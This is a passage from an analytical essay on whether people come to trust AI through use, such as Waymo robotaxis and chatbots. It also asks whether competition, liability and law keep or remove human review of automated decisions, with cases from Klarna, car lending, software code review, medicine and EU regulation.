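Comfort after a few rides is also weak evidence that the cars are safe. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, reports 201 collisions in the third quarter of 2026, or 6 per million miles, counting any contact however minor. At that rate, and with an average passenger ride of 4.25 miles, a passenger could expect roughly one collision in 39,000 rides. If the cars were ten times as dangerous, she would still have about a 97 percent chance of completing 100 rides without one. She can learn from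 her own rides that the car drives smoothly and stops at red lights, but she would need data from millions of rides to know how often it crashes.

Riding in a self-driving car doesn't seem to reduce people's wish for human control either. Three in four Americans in Batur and Pendyala's survey wanted to be able to take over a self-driving car if something went wrong, and the same share thought communities should have a say in how AI is used in transportation. People who had ridden in one were as likely to hold these views as people who hadn't. If this also holds for decisions about credit or benefits, applicants could become confident in the software and still want the right to a human decision.

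There is therefore some evidence from San Francisco that a population grows more trusting as use spreads, but little from the country as a whole. Pew's surveys suggest the opposite, at least if concern is a fair measure of distrust.

### Growth without general trust

The number of rides has grown much faster than trust. Alphabet's robotaxi company, Waymo, provided 50,000 paid rides a week in May 2024 (Oh, *Waymo's now serving more than 500,000 paid robotaxi rides every week*). InsideEVs' *Waymo Has Doubled Its Weekly Ridership In Under A Year* reports that weekly paid rides reached 250,000 in April 2025 and 500,000 in March 2026. By 2 September 2026, the service had opened to the public in 14 cities (Compton 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*).

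A company can grow this quickly among a fearful public because it needs so few customers. Even if each of those 500,000 rides had carried a different person, only about one American adult in 500 would have ridden. A quarter of adults, more than 60 million people, say they would be comfortable riding alone, so Waymo could multiply its business many times before it had to persuade anyone who is afraid.

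The latest figures also suggest that something other than fear held the service back in 2026. Rides in California fell from an average of 315,000 a week in June to about 288,000 in July and August. Hubbard reports a record 1.53 million rides in September, or about 357,000 a week, which was 50 percent more than a year before. The dip coincided with a pause of more than two months in Waymo's use of freeways, and rides recovered after the cars returned to them. The data don't show why people rode less, but longer journeys without freeways seem a likelier reason than a temporary rise in fear.

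Waymo may fall short of its plans. In February its co-chief executive promised more than a million paid rides a week by the end of 2026, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Co-CEO Outlines Path to 1 Million Weekly Trips in 2026* (2026). If California stayed at its September level, Waymo would have to provide more than 640,000 rides a week in other states, which is more than it provided company-wide in March.

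Chatbots provide even clearer evidence of use without trust. Gottfried and colleagues found that 49 percent of American adults used them in February 2026, while 71 percent thought that AI would make their personal information less secure. These shares add up to 120 percent, so at least 20 percent of adults must belong to both groups. That means at least four in ten chatbot users expected AI to make their information less secure and used it anyway. They probably did so because they found it useful, since about six in ten users said that chatbots made them more productive.

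So people use AI more whether or not they trust it, at least when it is convenient and they can ignore its answers or get out of a self-driving car. Use is even weaker evidence of trust among people with no alternative, such as job applicants who must complete an AI interview.

Driverless taxis also affect people who never chose to use them. Only 22 percent of adults in Batur and Pendyala's survey would be comfortable walking or cycling near one. Pedestrians can't refuse to share the street with the cars, but they can vote, and Claims Journal notes that Waymo expands much more slowly where a city or state has no rules for robotaxis. Pedestrians' fear could therefore delay the service in a way that reluctant passengers' fear can't. This could happen even in a city where the taxis are full, because passengers want a say over the cars as much as pedestrians do.

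## Whether competition removes human review

Even if people go on wanting a human decision, competition could take it away from them. Suppose one car lender has an analyst check every refusal, and another lets its software refuse customers on its own. If customers move to the second lender, the first must drop the check or lose business, whatever anyone there thinks of algorithms. This argument needs four premises:

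1. Human review costs a company more than it earns.
2. A company that drops it can charge less or answer sooner.
3. Customers care more about price and speed than about losing the human.
4. Neither law nor liability makes the company pay for the mistakes that review would have caught.

### Two forecasts that agree about the analyst

In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues predict that companies with strict human oversight will be at a serious disadvantage as AI improves, and may become unable to compete. They expect AI to make better and faster decisions, to work without tiring and to be copied for the price of the computing. Employers also pay taxes and meet safety rules for human staff, but have few equivalent costs for AI. In listing these incentives, Kulveit and colleagues don't ask whether customers might pay to keep a person, so they largely assume that customers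 won't.

Their forecast concerns systems more capable than today's. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, points out that they assume uninterrupted progress in AI. Evidence from today's companies can show whether the pressure exists, but not how strong it will become.

Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, expect markets to favour well-controlled AI, because AI that makes too many errors is bad for business. They accept that competitors sometimes race to cut safety, as American steamboat and meatpacking companies did in the 19th century. They think this happens when companies can leave others to bear the cost of accidents, and stops once regulation makes the companies pay. Their modern example is self-driving cars. Waymo was cautious and leads the industry, while Cruise expanded more aggressively,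 had worse safety results and fell behind, largely because it lost its licence.

Yet Narayanan and Kapoor agree with Kulveit and colleagues about human review of every decision. They think it gives up most of the benefit of automation, so it usually becomes a rubber stamp or loses out to less safe alternatives. They expect other controls to survive, such as audits, automatic shut-offs and monitoring that calls in a person when something looks wrong. Their own example of self-driving cars fits this, since the most successful company removed the driver.

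The two forecasts differ on whether people will keep control of AI as a whole, but barely on whether an analyst will read each customer's file. That review is what matters to a customer whom the software wrongly refuses.

### Klarna's return to human agents

Klarna, a Swedish buy-now-pay-later company, provides the best-known test of whether customers miss human agents. In early 2024 it launched a customer service chatbot that it said did the work of 700 full-time agents. Startups Magazine reports Klarna's claim that the average time to resolve a problem fell from 11 minutes to 2, with no loss of customer satisfaction.

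In 2025 Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that the company had focused too much on cost and that service had suffered. Klarna began recruiting people again, and IBTimes UK's *AI Layoffs Backfire* presents the company as a leading example of employers changing course.

But the change was small. The new scheme had two agents at the time, according to Mezha's *Шведська фінтех-компанія Klarna заявляла, що ШІ замінить службу підтримки*, a Ukrainian account of the Bloomberg report. By November 2025 the chatbot was doing the work of 853 agents and had saved about $60 million, as CXM (2025) reports from the company's earnings call. If that is an annual figure, it comes to $15 million a quarter, which is more than the $9 million net income Klarna reported for the second quarter of 2026 (*Q2 2026 Earnings Release*, 2026). So the company could hardly afford to go back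 to human agents.

Klarna does not plan to either. In February 2026 Siemiatkowski expected its workforce to fall from about 3,000 to under 2,000 by 2030. It was around 7,000 in 2022. The jobs he expects to last, according to Entrepreneur's *This Fintech Giant Plans to Cut One-Third of Roles By 2030*, include those dealing with large retailers, not shoppers. In November 2026 Klarna still used software for routine enquiries and people for complicated ones, according to IBTimes UK's *Firms That Replaced Human Workers With AI Are Now Having to Rehire*. The same month, Klarna's *From returns to restaurant bookings* announced an AI assistant that handles returns and other errands for a small group of early users.

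Klarna has therefore ended up with something like human review on request. Siemiatkowski said customers should always know they can speak to a person if they want to, and keeping that promise costs Klarna little as long as few customers ask.

It is hard to tell whether customers forced even this much. Klarna's active customers rose by 8 percent in the year to June 2026, to 120 million, so there was no obvious mass departure. But shoppers choose Klarna at a checkout for its payment terms, and most discover what its customer service is like only when something goes wrong. Until then, they can't penalize the company for removing human staff. The premise about customers is therefore true more often than their stated preferences suggest, but the reason is worse than indifference, because customers may care about human service and learn too late that it is gone.

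Other employers have also rehired for roles they had cut. In a survey of 2,000 American hiring managers by the staffing company Robert Half, 32 percent said their organisation had cut a role mainly because of AI or automation and later rehired for it. Of those, 38 percent, or about one in eight of all the managers surveyed, said AI had needed more human oversight or quality control than expected. Robert Half earns money when companies hire, so its figures warrant some caution, but they suggest that some companies misjudge the value of their workers before cutting jobs.

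Ford's experience also counts against the premise that people cost more than they earn. After its AI quality-control tools disappointed, Ford hired or promoted 350 veteran engineers over three years. Ingka, which runs most Ikea stores, has a chatbot that answers about 47 percent of enquiries, and it retrained many employees as interior design advisers. The advisers earn the company money by selling kitchens and sofas, so Ingka's example doesn't show that a company gains from paying people to check software.

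### Faster loans, but not cheaper ones

In lending, the evidence for the premise about cost is strong, at least in ordinary times. In the randomised experiment at a large American car lender, the software's loans defaulted less often than the human underwriters' and were more profitable, even before counting the underwriters' wages.

The same experiment casts some doubt on the premise about price. The software set higher interest rates, which would add about $136 to the first year's cost of a $31,000 loan. The lender could have charged less because fewer borrowers defaulted, but it kept the gain. A rival with equally good software might force rates down, but an experiment inside one company can't show that.

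Speed is the more likely advantage. A car dealer wants to finish the sale while the customer is still in the showroom, so the dealer may care about a quick answer even more than the customer does.

If speed won many customers, however, lenders that rely on analysts should have been losing market share or automating. In the American car-loan data, the share of loans decided by software hardly changed between 2018 and 2022. The financing arms of car makers mostly lend to buyers of their own brands, which may protect them from rivals, and five years is a short time for an industry to change. Still, this is the most direct evidence available, and competition did not remove loan officers in those years.

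Those lenders' analysts were worth their salaries when the pandemic began. A lender that had dismissed its analysts in 2019 to match a cheaper rival would have struggled to replace them in time. Competition favors the company with the lowest costs this year, so it could remove reviewers who are worth their salaries only in an occasional bad year.

Whether a lender can afford human review depends mainly on the size of the loan. A car lender can easily afford $4 for a six-minute review, but Klarna can't afford that for every purchase. It handled $36.6 billion of purchases in the second quarter of 2026 and later that year reported 3.8 million transactions a day. These figures imply an average purchase of about $106. After payment processing, funding and expected losses, Klarna kept 1.22 percent of the value, or about $1.29 per purchase. Having a person check each one would cost about three times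 that, which is enough to explain why nobody does it, even without competition.

### A company that doubled its output of code

Software development offers evidence on whether people keep reviewing work when output grows quickly and no law requires review. In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double their productivity within a year, measured by the number of pull requests, or proposed changes to the company's code. Normally a colleague reads a proposed change before it becomes part of the product.

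He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, analysed 196,212 of these code changes by 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026. Monthly output per active developer rose from 21.2 changes to 44.3, and by the end AI had written about 90 percent of them. More people were also writing code, so total volume grew 3.1 times, while the number of reviewers grew only 1.5 times.

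The share of changes that a person reviewed fell from 89 to 68 percent, and the share on which a reviewer wrote a comment fell from 39 to 21 percent. Automated review rose from about 19 to 84 percent of changes. The table applies these shares to the growth in volume, with the number of changes in early 2025 set to 100.

| | Early 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| All changes | 100 | 310 |
| A person reviewed and commented | 39 | 65 |
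| A person approved without comment | 50 | 146 |
| No person reviewed | 11 | 99 |

People reviewed more code than before, but about nine times as many changes went through without human review. The typical reviewer kept commenting on about three changes a month and approved roughly twice as many as before without comment. That is what one would expect from reviewers with twice the work, though an approval without comment can still follow a real review, since a good change may need none.

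Whether the company lost anything is uncertain. The share of changes that developers later had to undo stayed about the same, and they were no more likely to follow AI-written changes with bug fixes than with new features. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but warn that these measures miss outages, hidden defects and code that becomes hard to maintain, any of which might take longer than ten months to appear.

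The company also had no limit on spending on AI tools, so others may not see the same gains. The pressure came from a target set by its own management, not from a competitor, which suggests that review can decline well before a rival makes it necessary.

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) finds a similar decline in the review of public code for AI research, based on 54,000 to 162,000 accepted changes per quarter. People reviewed AI-written changes less often than others, with a median gap of 8.1 percentage points, but the gap disappears when the figures are weighted by contributor. Among contributors the paper calls fleet operators, apparently people who run many AI agents at once, the review rate fell from about 50 percent in early 2024 to below 30 percent. People wrote fewer comments per line on every kind of change, including those with no trace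 of AI. At He's company, too, people were about as likely to review a developer's AI-written changes as her other changes. Overworked reviewers seem to cut back on all their reviewing, so keeping software away from some decisions may not protect human review of them.

### Who pays for the mistakes

Liability is the most obvious reason for a company to keep reviewers whom its rivals have dropped. Let $e$ be the share of decisions the software gets wrong, $c$ the share of those mistakes a reviewer catches, $p$ the chance that a wronged person makes a successful claim, and $L$ what that claim costs the company. Leaving aside the correct decisions that a reviewer spoils, avoided claims pay for a review that costs $r$ if

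$$e\,c\,p\,L > r.$$

Suppose the software gets 2 percent of decisions wrong, reviewers catch half of those mistakes and 5 percent of wronged people claim successfully. A $4 review then pays for itself only if the average successful claim costs more than $8,000. In 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia rejected Air Canada's argument that its chatbot was responsible for its own actions, and held the airline responsible for the chatbot's wrong advice about a bereavement discount. The ruling matters as a principle, but it cost the airline only about C$800.

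With the same percentages, a missed tumour that leads to a $500,000 claim would justify spending up to $250 on reviewing each scan. Liability therefore gives a much stronger reason to keep human review in medicine than in consumer credit or customer service. New EU product liability rules, which cover software sold from 9 December 2026, are likely to widen this difference because they allow compensation for injury, damaged property and lost data, but not for a wrongly refused loan.

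Insurance could strengthen or weaken these incentives. A company whose insurer pays for all its mistakes has less reason to prevent them. In January 2026 Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies. A company with such an exclusion bears those losses itself, so it has more reason to catch mistakes. But these policies mainly cover harms such as injuries and property damage, so the exclusions hardly affect a lender that refuses loans to the wrong people. An insurer could do more to reward careful review, rather than mere sign-off, by offering cheaper cover to companies whose reviewers catch mistakes planted in their queues.

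Professional licences keep people in place more directly, because software can't hold one. If only a doctor may refuse care, an insurer must keep at least one doctor, however cheap its rivals become. The Mayo Clinic uses more than 250 AI models, mostly in radiology, but employs 55 percent more radiologists than in 2016, when the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said that hospitals should stop training them. Prospect cites these figures in support of Narayanan and Kapoor's view, but they don't separate the effect of licensing from that of rising demand for scans. Licensing also doesn't stop review from becoming nominal, as the allegations about Cigna's doctors suggest. Where the law requires a professional, competition may reduce the time spent on each case long before it removes the professional.

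Unions can keep people in work where an employer can't easily move. The contract that dockworkers on the US East and Gulf coasts ratified in February 2025 keeps a ban on fully automated equipment, and ships bound for New York can't easily unload at a cheaper port abroad. But the dockworkers were protecting jobs, and a union with that aim may accept automated decisions in exchange for pay or job security.

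Companies might also keep human service by charging for it. Siemiatkowski has called human service "a VIP thing" and compared it to hand-stitched clothing, according to ITPro's *Klarna CEO Sebastian Siemiatkowski might be calming his tone on AI replacement*. Some customers would surely pay, but Klarna promotes its newest paid plans with cashback and other benefits rather than access to a person. It has 2 million paying members, under 2 percent of its active customers. Charging would also exclude many of the people who most need human service, because people wrongly refused a loan or a benefit by software are often short of money.

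### Whether legislators yield too

Like companies, countries compete for business, so governments might repeal their requirements for human review to attract it. Kulveit and colleagues expect companies that gain from AI to spend some of their growing wealth persuading governments and the public to accept the change.

Some of this is visible in the EU, where supporters of the Digital Omnibus say looser rules will make Europe more competitive. In *The Digital Omnibus is going on summer break. Your rights are not* (2026), EDRi complains that the Commission listened disproportionately to industry, and describes a race to the bottom in which the EU weakens rights because other places do. Britain has gone further, dropping prior review for most decisions and legally requiring its data regulator to weigh privacy against innovation and competition.

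But people who want looser rules are also disappointed. Barczentewicz (2026) complains in *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* that the Council's May draft deleted three of the Commission's four main GDPR reforms and kept Article 22's right not to be subject to an automated decision. In June, a group of governments led by Germany and Poland blocked the data reforms. According to EDRi, some governments wanted to wait because the draft didn't loosen the rules enough. Even the package that postponed the AI Act's high-risk duties added bans on AI-generated child sexual abuse material and on intimate images made without consent.

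California and Italy brought in new requirements for a human decision in the same months. If competition between governments worked like competition between companies, places with so much business to lose should have been relaxing such requirements instead.

The most likely explanation is that these duties cost companies little and are hard to escape by moving. A company that dismisses 50 people a year and spends two hours on each case needs 100 hours of a manager's time, less than the invented lender would spend in a day on reviewing its refusals in advance. The GDPR also applies to foreign companies that serve people in the EU, so weaker laws at home give a foreign lender no advantage in that market. Developers have more choice about where to launch a new system first, so the competitiveness argument is stronger against the AI Act's design duties, which are the ones the EU postponed. This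 explanation fits the pattern, but the evidence is only a handful of laws over two years. A recession would test it better, because governments may then be more willing to weaken protections for the sake of jobs.

### The weakest premise in each sector

The argument fails at different points in different sectors.

| Sector | Weakest premise | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Car loans | Lower prices | In the randomised experiment, the software charged more |
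| Credit for small purchases | Law, within the EU | Review costs more than a purchase earns, but Article 22 still demands an exception |
| Customer service | Customers' priorities, for difficult problems | Klarna brought people back for complicated cases |
| Software development | Cost of review | Slow-appearing defects may cost more than the reviewers did |
| Medicine | Law and liability | Claims are large, and some decisions need a licensed professional |
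| Dismissals in Italy and California | Law | An employer that skips the human decision risks a void dismissal or a penalty |

The argument is strongest for small, frequent decisions that are rarely worth a lawsuit, such as removing a post or refusing an instalment plan for a pair of shoes. Companies automated many of these long ago, and the remaining human work is mostly reviewing decisions when someone asks.

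Some important decisions affect people who aren't the customer. A recruitment company sells its services to employers, so an applicant who wants a human to read her application can't put pressure on the company by refusing to buy. She can apply elsewhere, but the employer loses little while applicants outnumber jobs. The premise about customers then holds however strongly applicants object, and only the law, or an employer's fear of missing good candidates, prevents the removal of human review.

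A benefits office has no competitors, so the argument that competition removes human review doesn't apply to it. But government budget cuts could remove its reviewers just as surely, and claimants couldn't take their claims to another office.
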